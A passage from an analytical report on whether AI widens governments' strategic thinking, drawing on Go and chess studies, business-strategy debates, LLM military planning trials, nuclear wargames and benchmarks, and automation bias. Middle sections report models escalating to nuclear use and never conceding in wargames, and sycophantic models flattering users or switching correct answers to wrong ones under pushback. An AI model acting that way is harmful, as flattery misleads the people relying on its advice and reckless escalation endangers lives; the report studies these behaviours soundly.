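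Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. An idea only needs to be new to the person to widen their thinking. For example, a cabinet that considers a partial alert for the first time is thinking more widely, even though any general staff already knows about partial alerts.

A new option is not always easy to distinguish from a new framing. The introduction to a 2026 special issue of the journal Strategy Science, *Can AI Do Strategy?*, distinguishes them by whether people keep their existing model of what causes what. Predicting whether the neighbour will attack if more troops arrive uses the existing model, as does estimating the effect of an alert. Asking whether an arrangement that calmed some other border would work here extends the model slightly. Working out what would leave neither side with a reason to mass troops may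 require a new one. At that level, the introduction assigns AI to recombine concepts and test assumptions, and people to define the problem and commit to an answer.

### A test for widening

A good test of whether people are thinking more widely is whether they can explain a new idea, use it without the machine and give reasons for rejecting it. A longer list of options doesn't prove this, since a language model can produce forty variants of the partial alert in a minute.

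A minister who understands the partial alert can explain that it readies the most important crews on the first night and limits the harm if the alarm is false. In the next crisis, on another border, she can propose it herself without the software. She can also say when it would be a mistake, for instance when a half-measure might tempt the neighbour to strike before the rest of the army is ready. But if she approves a plan only because the software ranked it first, the software has not widened her thinking, even if the plan succeeds.

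Hill and Blair's commander, faced with a disastrous-looking AI plan that nobody can explain, could still reasonably accept it if the system had been right in hundreds of similar cases. The commander would then be delegating to the system, and would understand war no better than before.

One objection is that the test seems stricter for ideas from machines than for ideas from people, since experts often can't explain their own best ideas. To be fair, the test should require only an explanation of what the idea is supposed to achieve and which assumption would ruin it if false. A second difficulty is that ministers rarely master the details of any plan, whoever wrote it. But if their staff pass the test, ministers can question the staff, and the government as a whole has gained an idea.

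### Go after AlphaGo

The best evidence that people can learn new ideas from machines comes from board games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and by the end of 2017 there were other programs stronger than any human. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared how professionals played before and after these programs appeared.

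The researchers took more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had the program KataGo choose its own best move and estimate how often that move and the player's move would lead to a win. A move's quality is 100 minus the difference between the two percentages. If KataGo's move would win 55 percent of the time and the player's 52 percent, the player's move scores 97. To measure novelty, they found the move at which each game's sequence first differed from every earlier game in the records. The earlier this happened, the more novel the game.

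The quality of players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier. Before the new programs, the move that first departed from recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

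The paper's title credits novelty with the improvement, but these figures show that new moves were still slightly worse than familiar ones. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, and only one of those is a new move. Most of the improvement must therefore have come in the other moves. Novelty may still have helped indirectly, for example by leading players into positions where they had to think for themselves.

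Players could also have improved by memorising what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 percent of human moves matched KataGo's choice. The other 60 percent improved as well.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had left every recorded sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 still got better.
- Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.
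- The rise in novelty remained after the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between machines to the records, as if they dated from before 2016.

They conclude that memory can't be the whole explanation. This comes close to showing that people can use what they learned from the machine when it isn't there, because a professional can't consult a program during a game.

The study compares play before and after the programs arrived, with no group of professionals whom the programs couldn't have influenced. Other changes in how professionals train could have contributed, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the novelty and whether novelty caused the better play. The study also uses KataGo to judge the quality of play, so players who have adopted a machine's preferences will score well. That is acceptable in Go because the machines beat human players.

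Game records can't show whether players could explain their moves, but an earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), reports that observing an AI's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions. If that is right, a government would learn more from software that shows how it reached its options than from software that only ranks them.

### Teaching grandmasters

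A chess experiment tested learning more directly. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. PNAS later published the work as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), but the scores below come from the 2023 preprint.

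AlphaZero turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept is a direction in the space of those numbers. For each concept, they looked for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that still fitted a plan AlphaZero had made. This favours simple concepts, because most of the vector's entries end up at or near zero. They kept a concept only if another AI could learn it from examples and it contained information missing from human games.

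They then turned the concepts into puzzles. Each grandmaster first solved a set unaided, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. The preprint reports percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
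| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one of them by only a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The experiment shows that such learning is possible, but it is too small to show how much to expect.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with a bishop, while AlphaZero put the bishop on a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the pawn's advance spoiled Black's plan and gave White a target to attack. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, but later solved two of four new ones.

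Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. In the last round, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers suspect that the players overthought or were drawn to familiar strategies. But a player who considers an idea and rejects it for a reason has passed part of the test for widening, even though this scoring counts the answer as wrong. One player rejected a pawn advance because Black seemed able to reply with a rook move and keep his extra material, whereas AlphaZero judged that the rook would be badly placed there.

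### From the board to the border

Anyone who doubts AlphaZero's evaluation of a chess position can play it out many times and count the wins, but a cabinet faces a particular crisis only once. Chess also has fixed rules for which moves are legal and what counts as winning. In a border crisis, the two governments may not even agree on whether a cyberattack on a power station would be an act of war.

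Both game studies used programs that were already better than any human. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* treats this as a necessary condition for measuring how AI affects people, because the program provides the standard for judging human decisions. No program provides such a standard in statecraft, so if ministers began to make more unusual decisions after adopting a language model, nobody could calculate whether the decisions had got better.

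The teaching would also be harder, because only a few crises resemble the one at the border. Grandmasters learned from several positions that shared one concept, and a chess teacher can find as many of those as they want. Planners could simulate hundreds more crises, including with language models as players, but its designers or its training data would determine how the simulated neighbour behaved, and officers might only learn how to beat the simulator.

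AlphaZero also assumes that its opponent will play perfectly. Human players sometimes choose a slightly worse move because it is more likely to make another human go wrong. Governments face human opponents too, but in a crisis they usually want to prevent mistakes. A signal that a perfect opponent would read correctly could still start a war if a tired, frightened one misreads it.

Some military work, such as planning aerial refuelling, is closer to chess because the rules are fairly stable and planners find out the same day whether the aircraft got their fuel. Machines could probably teach people new methods there, much as they did in Go. For strategy, the studies support the weaker conclusion that even the best people in a field studied for centuries had overlooked good ideas and could learn some of them from a few examples.

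The players mostly learned new ways to pursue the same goal under the same rules. Learning to give up material to gain space may also have changed somewhat how they saw a position. But neither study shows people getting from a machine a new idea of what they should be trying to achieve.

Widening strategic thinking doesn't always require a score for each idea. If a language model suggests that a neighbouring country may be afraid of next month's military exercise, a minister can ask the ambassador, check that country's newspapers, or send a private message. The model only has to suggest something worth checking, which it can do without being better than people at statecraft. Boden expected that producing new ideas would be easier for computers than evaluating them. A government can use a system with that weakness as long as its own people evaluate the ideas and have time to do so.

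### What business scholars disagree about

Scholars of business strategy disagree about how far AI's success in games carries over to open-ended decisions. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), published in a special issue of *Strategy Science*, presents opposing answers to its title question.

Felipe Csaszar says AI can get better at strategy if scholars find ways to check whether a strategy is good. Chess programs improve because each game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but strategy has no comparable signal. He therefore wants forecasting tasks with known outcomes, expert comparisons of human and machine plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. In the systems he has in mind, AI agents work over many rounds, with one proposing a plan, another attacking it, and others simulating competitors and customers.

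His main evidence comes from start-ups. Csaszar and colleagues picked ten business plans at random from applications to a European accelerator, a programme that funds and advises new firms. Half of the applications had been successful. They had GPT-3.5, an early language model, write its own version of each plan, and investors showed at least as much interest in the model's plans as in those of entrepreneurs the accelerator had admitted. That is impressive for such an old model, but the investors were judging firms that didn't exist yet, so we can't learn from an experiment like this which plans would have made money.

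The same paper tries out a language model as a devil's advocate. Given a business school's plan to specialise in technology, the model produced 15 objections, for example that a curriculum built around current trends would soon be out of date. Csaszar and colleagues consider the objections reasonable and think an expert might have made them too. They see the advantage in cost, and in avoiding the reluctance people feel about contradicting a chief executive. That reluctance matters at least as much in a cabinet, where someone with an awkward objection may keep quiet in the hope of promotion.

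Teppo Felin argues that AI learns from the past and from what is typical, while strategy depends on a theory of the future that most people don't yet share. He imagines a language model trained on everything written by 1633, when Galileo was on trial for holding that the Earth goes round the Sun. He says the model would have classified the idea as delusional.

A language model trained on texts available in 1633 probably would have rejected heliocentrism, as would most educated people at the time. But to widen strategic thinking, the model only has to mention the theory. Copernicus had published it 90 years earlier, so it would have been in the training material. Felin's description of AI also fits AlphaZero poorly, since that program studied no human games and found ideas that were missing from them. A defender of his view could answer that AlphaZero needed fixed rules and millions of scored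 games. Felin and Csaszar largely agree that strategy lacks these, but disagree about whether anyone can supply them.

Felin's evidence about investors is harder to dismiss. He cites Bonelli's study of venture capital firms that adopted machine learning. The firms became better at picking companies that resembled past successes and less likely to back the unusual ones that occasionally become enormous. James Evans reports something similar in science. Researchers who use AI receive far more citations, but the range of questions they study narrows and shifts towards areas with plenty of data. If the same happened to intelligence staffs, each analyst could produce better work while the government as a whole looked at fewer kinds of threat.

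Karim Lakhani thinks critics compare AI with an ideal strategist who doesn't exist. He argues that most innovation recombines old ideas, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier work. He cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did 40 percent better on tasks within the model's abilities and 20 percent worse on tasks beyond them. So the tool helps people who know which kind of task they have, but in strategy they often won't know.

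Mari Sako objects that faster search is little use until somebody has decided which problem to solve. Software may suggest problems, but in her view the choice among them depends on who is choosing. Jessica Hullman is more open to using AI at this early stage, because language models can point out gaps in a vague description of a problem. But she also cites research showing that these models are surprisingly poor at noticing when information is missing. A government should therefore be careful about assuming that its analysts have overlooked nothing just because a model found no gaps.

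Evans has the most practical proposal for combining viewpoints. Commercial systems consider several lines of thought internally and then present one polished answer. In experiments he describes, people who received a single credible recommendation felt confident but were bad at telling true new information from false. People judged better, and their confidence matched their performance more closely, when two AI systems with opposite leanings argued in front of them. For the border crisis, this suggests showing ministers the best cases for 0.1 and for 0.7 before showing them 0.4.

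*Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises the experiment most relevant to a crisis, in which Kanis and others examined how people picture a strategic problem when they are short of time and when they have a language model. With the model, people took in more aspects of the problem but understood them less deeply, and their foresight didn't improve. The introduction adds that the model's contributions risk overloading people with information and weakening their sense that the resulting strategy is their own. By the test given earlier, the model gave people more material but didn't widen their thinking much.

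All of this evidence comes from firms and, in Evans's case, from scientists and members of the public. Firms can survive failed ideas more easily than governments can. A venture fund can back thirty strange ideas, lose its money on most of them and still do well if one succeeds, so software that misses the rare success has a serious fault. The government at the border can't spread its risk this way, and it could lose a city if one strange idea fails. The business studies therefore give it a better reason to consider unusual options than to act on them.

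## Whether language models add options or repeat familiar ones

Cabinets get most of their options from staff officers and advisers, some of whom now draft with a language model. If the model suggests courses of action that the staff would have missed, the cabinet has more to choose from, but if it gives every staff the same sensible suggestions, governments could end up considering fewer options than before, even though each paper is better written.

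### How planners use a language model

Armed forces often draft plans in an operational planning team. War on the Rocks describes this as a temporary group of officers from intelligence, logistics, communications and other branches who analyse a mission, develop and compare courses of action, and recommend one to the commander. A course of action outlines which units do what, where and when.

The team can ask a language model for the first draft. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes such a system from the US Army's research laboratory. The system gives the model excerpts from military doctrine, and the commander adds the mission as text and images. The model writes plans within seconds, then revises them after the commander says what is wrong. Human planners need far longer for each plan and so tend to stop after a few, while a model can write a tenth plan as easily as the first.

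A model can also play the adversary. Officers describe the neighbour's forces, aims and leaders, announce their own move and ask for the reply. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) mentions predicting an adversary's moves as a possible use, and notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to consider the situation from their opponents' point of view. On a human staff, the person who plays the adversary has usually gone to the same schools and read the same reports as everyone else.

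The team can also give the model its plan and ask how the plan could fail. Unlike a staff member, the model doesn't risk a promotion by criticising it. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army's staff college in which language models helped to wargame courses of action, a step where staff talk through each of their moves, the enemy's reaction and their own reply. According to the article, the models made this work faster, deeper and more rigorous. A model may still approve a plan in which the force runs out of fuel halfway, so there is good reason to connect it to a combat simulator, as Yilmaz, Meyer zu Drewer and Moore did.

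Language models most exceed what a human staff can do when an exercise has to be repeated many times. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, needed 214 national security experts to form 48 teams for one wargame. They then had language models play the same game 80 times for each variation they wanted to test. In the border crisis, a staff could simulate 100 crises in which the government begins with a full alert and 100 in which it begins with a private message to the neighbour. If 30 of the crises with the alert ended in war and only 12 of those with the message did, the staff would have a reason to examine the message option more closely. They would also have to ask whether the difference reflects how neighbours behave or how the model portrays them.

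When one model plays both sides, the game lacks the human opponents that Schelling valued, and any surprise has to come from the same system that wrote the plan.

### Hundreds of answers to one problem

The largest claims about added options come from the US Air Force, whose DASH trials have compared planning software with human teams. The trials counted options, but they aren't a clean test of language models because programmers wrote many of the tools during the first trial.

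In the first trial, people worked with the software. The Air Force's initial analysis found that the tools doubled the number of problems people could handle and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to the trade outlet Breaking Defense. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that in the second trial, the software generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A general told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all the plans would work and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. At one minute per plan, checking one company's plans from that hour would take more than 100 hours.

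The software did better in the third trial. Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that it needed less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for people, and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. However, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, so the people may have been at a disadvantage.

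All these figures come from the Air Force, and they count solutions without measuring how different they are. Three hundred solutions to one problem might differ only in their aircraft, routes and refuelling times. Those variations could be very useful to an air operations centre, but they wouldn't give a cabinet more strategies to choose from.

### Models in the leader's chair

Most experiments on language models and strategy let the model make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) invented eight countries and had one model run all of them for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tried five models and three starting points: a calm world, an invasion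 and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Since the same model governed all eight countries, the experiment can't separate a model's own aggressiveness from the effect of facing copies of itself.

Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in a war game where an American carrier group meets many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and a new AI weapon later misfires and causes Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first and, after the accident, to increase domestic weapons production.

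A cautious model may not be a good adviser. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game in which an AI version of the US National Security Council acted with more restraint than the human players in the same role. China invaded Taiwan when it played against the AI and backed down when it played against the humans. The comparison is too small to generalise from, but it shows why counting aggressive moves can't measure how good a strategy is.

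Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises, mostly against each other, over 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a certain level:

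| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose its all-out war deliberately, whereas GPT-5.2 chose lesser steps both times and the game, which includes random accidents, turned them into full exchanges. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

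The most important result for a staff looking for options is that no model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 possible actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. The games also had winners and losers, which probably discouraged concessions. Whatever the reason, a cabinet that relied on such a model in a losing war might have to think of concessions on its own.

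### The same question asked again

Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI have tested models with large sets of short questions instead of long games. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what a state should do in 400 scenarios and swapped the countries involved. The models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the United States and Britain.

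*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 nuclear scenarios to eight newer models and collected about 380,000 answers. This time the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike least often to the United States, in 10 percent of answers, and most often to North Korea, in 31 percent. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. The models and the questions had both changed since 2025, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier one. But a ministry that still corrects for the bias found in 2025 might now be correcting in the wrong direction.

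These models appear much less aggressive than Payne's. They recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of escalation answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58 percent. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. How aggressive a model appears seems to depend a good deal on whether it plays a leader who wants to win or answers a single multiple-choice question.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers. All five replies agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five replies. A minister who asked only once would get a clear recommendation and no sign that the next reply might be very different. This variety adds little to a government's thinking, because it comes from chance rather than a new reason.

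### People with a model beside them

All these experiments show how models behave when they choose for themselves. Researchers have done much less work on what people consider after a model advises them. Jensen and colleagues leave that to future work and recommend collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios. A suitable experiment might give the border crisis to 40 teams of officials and let half of them use a model. Observers would count the distinct options that each team discussed seriously and could defend without the model.

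The first Air Force trial comes closest because people used the tools, but its problems were tactical. In the War on the Rocks account of a planning team with a language model, the officers who kept using it seemed to get better answers, though the article suggests they may have been self-selected. The experiment by Kanis and others studied people using a model and found more breadth but less depth.

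We therefore can't infer that an aggressive model will make its users aggressive. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats this readily could make such threats seem normal. That is possible, but a minister might also be appalled by the suggestion and trust the tool less afterwards.

### Four better ideas that are really one

Suppose four officers work separately on the border crisis, and each comes up with a different idea. Each idea has a 20 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would ruin it, and the flaws are unrelated. The chance that all four fail is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or less than 2 in 1,000.

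Now suppose all four consult the same language model. Its suggestions lead each of them to the partial alert and help improve it, reducing the chance of a fatal flaw to 10 percent. Each officer now has a better idea, but because they all have the same one, the chance that the government has nothing that works is also 10 percent, about 60 times as high as before.

The calculation overstates the value of variety in two ways. Officers who attended the same staff college have related ideas even without a model. And variety helps only if somebody discovers the flaw in time to switch to another plan. A government that has to pick one idea blindly and stick to it is better off with the shared one, which works 90 percent of the time instead of 80.

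The same reasoning applies between countries. An ally's staff gives a useful second opinion partly because it thinks differently. If both staffs have consulted similar models, their agreement looks like independent confirmation but isn't. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it leaves fewer people able to recognise deception or surprise that the shared models miss.

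A rival could use the same model to guess what a government will do. This would work better with models that answer consistently. Gemini gave the same reply all five times to 72 percent of the escalation questions, while DeepSeek did so for only 25 percent. Being predictable can also help the government, since a neighbour that correctly expects a purely defensive alert has less reason to strike first.

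### How alike the answers are

Doshi and Hauser, among others, argued in 2024 that language models could narrow what people produce as a group. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, then measured on a large scale how similar the models' own answers were. They had each model answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists. The researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

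In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues warn that consulting several models may not bring real diversity if developers train them in similar ways.

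Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity score of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a style, so they look alike even if their ideas differ, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. This suggests that the models repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison implied.

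Neither team knows how varied human answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot, but they didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The nuclear benchmark is closer to statecraft than metaphors are, although its models only chose among options that people had written. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models two at a time, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because every model's answer was no at least 99 percent of the time. Two governments using different models might therefore get different advice in a crisis but the same advice about building a bomb. Most people would probably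 want that uniform answer, but a staff that needs to understand why a frightened neighbour might build a bomb shouldn't count on a model to produce the argument unprompted.

### Agreement with the user

A model can also narrow people's thinking by repeating their own views back to them, which researchers call sycophancy. This doesn't make the views within a group more alike. If a model agrees with both a hawk and a dove in a cabinet, the two still disagree afterwards, but each has heard fewer objections.

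*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests by Fanous and others, who found sycophantic behaviour in 58 percent of medical and mathematical cases. In about 15 percent, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. The paper also describes an experiment in which people became more certain and more extreme after talking to an agreeable model, and rated its answers as better.

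*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined quarrels between people in two studies with 1,604 participants. In one, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that was either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were less inclined to treat others considerately. A leader in a border crisis has a similar problem, since ending the crisis may depend on admitting that the neighbouring country has a point.

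In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 people each worked on ten of 30 standard decision problems. They said which way they were leaning, consulted a model and then decided. The framing of the model's advice favoured each person's initial leaning. According to the paper, there has been very little evidence on how sycophancy affects decisions.

Models don't always side with the boss, however. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a company vice president on whether to put more money into an earlier investment. When the investment had gone badly and the vice president wanted to put in more, the model supported this in none of 500 cases. After good results, it supported the same proposal in only 28 of 500 cases. When the vice president instead proposed moving the money elsewhere after good results, the model supported continued investment in 429 of 500 cases (calculated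 from the published totals). So after good results it mostly opposed the vice president either way, which is not much more informative than always agreeing.

In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 wargame studies, argues that authoritarian governments whose leaders distrust their own officers may replace them with loyal AI agents. These agents would probably reinforce whatever the leader already wanted. Schneider's argument is a prediction that hasn't been tested, but such a change would make the existing problem of isolated leaders worse.

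### The first draft

People tend to stay close to a number or plan they see before forming their own view, which psychologists call anchoring. If a model's draft for the border crisis is about which units to alert, the staff may argue for an hour about air defence crews and ammunition loaders and never ask why the neighbour is massing troops. Correcting the draft improves it but also makes it harder for the staff to abandon.

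The procedure in *COA-GPT* risks anchoring the commander on the model's draft, because the model writes first and the commander responds. None of the experiments described here measured this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare staffs that started from a model's draft with staffs that started from a blank page, and check how far each group's final plans differed from the model's proposal.

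### Ways to restore variety

Changing the wording of a request is the cheapest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first plainly and then with five other wordings. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling images, and another told it to work out what most models would write and avoid that. To count ideas, the researchers used an effective number,

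N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of idea i. Two equally common ideas give N = 2, while a split of 90 to 10 gives only about 1.4.

With the two wordings just described, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that could be sorted by idea. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The share of answers that fitted no clear idea about doubled, and nobody checked whether the more unusual metaphors were any good. Rewording therefore makes the most common idea less dominant, but this test doesn't show that it adds new ideas.

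Changing the language can also strongly affect what a model recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same decision in an invented conflict over a resource called "oranium" and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A planner could quickly check how firm a recommendation is by repeating the question in another language. If the recommendation changes, the planner has learned something about the model rather than the crisis, because the facts are the same.

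Consulting several models is more promising for questions on which they differ. A staff that asked three models about escalation would probably see real disagreement. For open-ended ideas, the warning from Jiang and colleagues still applies, and nobody has shown that a staff using three models considers more kinds of option than a staff using one.

A staff can also assign opposing roles to language models. Lamparth and colleagues had each model simulate a whole team of players and their discussion, and they describe the result as "farcical harmony". The simulated players barely engaged with each other, and even describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change their choices. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be better at staying in character. Opposing AI systems did help people judge in the experiments Evans describes, but those experiments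 didn't count new options.

The last remedy is for people to write down their own ideas before they consult the model. This should protect them from anchoring on its draft, but showing the model what they wrote makes it more likely to agree with them. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic when users stated a view than when they asked a question, and more so when the view was in the first person. A staff could ask the model a neutral question without sharing its own list, then compare the two. This takes little effort, but none of the studies here tested whether it produces more varied plans.

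### None of the above

Search has the most evidence of the three kinds of widening. The Air Force trials show that software can quickly produce many workable solutions to tactical problems. For strategy, the most direct test is a small part of the nuclear benchmark. Jensen and colleagues repeated 17 of their questions with an extra choice, "None of the above", which let the eight models propose something else. The models did so in 40 of 136 answers.

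Two of the researchers who wrote the scenarios then read the proposals without knowing which model had made them. For 28 of the 40, at least one researcher thought the proposal matched the listed option the model usually chose. The models mostly combined existing options or attached conditions, for instance by backing diplomacy with pressure. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity. Such proposals can help a tired staff, but an experienced diplomat would probably have thought of most of them.

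There is much less evidence that models offer new framings. The best candidate comes from the questions on arms control, which asked whether or not a state should cooperate with an agreement. In 14 of 24 answers, the models chose neither option and instead proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which was the most natural answer but one the question had left out. That would help a minister whose staff had reduced a negotiation to yes or no. But it still only addresses whether to cooperate, and none of these experiments shows a model leading officials to a different understanding of what a crisis is about.

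The results of combining viewpoints depend on where the viewpoints come from. When one model invented a whole team, the members agreed too easily, but people judged better when separate systems argued opposite cases. A government facing a crisis with a neighbouring country could also put it to several models and show the minister where their recommendations differ and what each assumes about the neighbour. The minister might then ask which assumption is right, or might choose the model whose answer she already preferred.

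## Automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion

A minister weighing several recommendations has to decide how far to trust each one. She shows automation bias if she relies on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion if she rejects its advice when she has good reason to follow it.

### Following, missing and refusing

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice. For example, the classifier labels a fuel lorry at the airfield as a missile launcher, and the analyst confirms the label even though she can see that the vehicle has no launch tubes. In an error of omission, someone misses what the machine didn't flag. A real launcher stands at the edge of the same picture without a yellow box around it, and the analyst, who is used to checking only the boxes, goes on to the next picture. Omissions are harder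 to discover afterwards because there is no recommendation for an investigator to ask her about.

An averse analyst, by contrast, dismisses a correct label because the software once mistook a haystack for a tank, even though it has been right far more often than she has. Kahn and colleagues think such refusals can do as much harm as blind trust, and cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. They add that a person without automation bias isn't necessarily averse, since she may be using the system well.

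It can be reasonable to trust a machine that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a classifier identifies 95 of every 100 vehicles correctly and an analyst working alone identifies about 80. If she has no other evidence, she should accept its label. She will then be wrong about five vehicles in 100, and each of those mistakes may look foolish in hindsight. If she accepted its labels just as readily in snow, where she knew it was right only 60 times in 100, that would be automation bias. To identify automation bias or algorithm aversion, a researcher has to know how accurate the machine is, how accurate the person is alone, and what the person had reason to believe about both.

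People also follow bad advice from other people. An analyst who accepts the classifier's wrong label might also have accepted it from a confident sergeant. To show that people defer to machines more than to other people, an experiment therefore needs a comparison group that gets the same advice from a human.

### What deference is worth

Suppose an officer has to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. On his own, he is right 80 percent of the time. A machine is right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to his. Out of 1,000 aircraft, both identify 720 correctly and both get 20 wrong. Only the machine is right on 180, and only the officer is right on 80. His attitude to the machine matters only in those last 260 cases, because the machine's advice agrees with him in the rest.

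Officer A is sceptical. When he and the machine disagree, he accepts 55 percent of its correct advice and rejects 90 percent of its wrong advice. He makes 720 + 99 + 72 = 891 correct identifications. Officer B is more trusting. He accepts 90 percent of the correct advice but rejects only half of the wrong advice, which gives him 720 + 162 + 40 = 922. B makes fewer mistakes overall, even though he follows wrong advice on 40 aircraft, compared with 8 for A.

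In general, if h is the officer's accuracy, m the machine's, a the share of correct contradicting advice he accepts and r the share of wrong contradicting advice he rejects, then

accuracy = h·m + (1 − h)·m·a + h·(1 − m)·r

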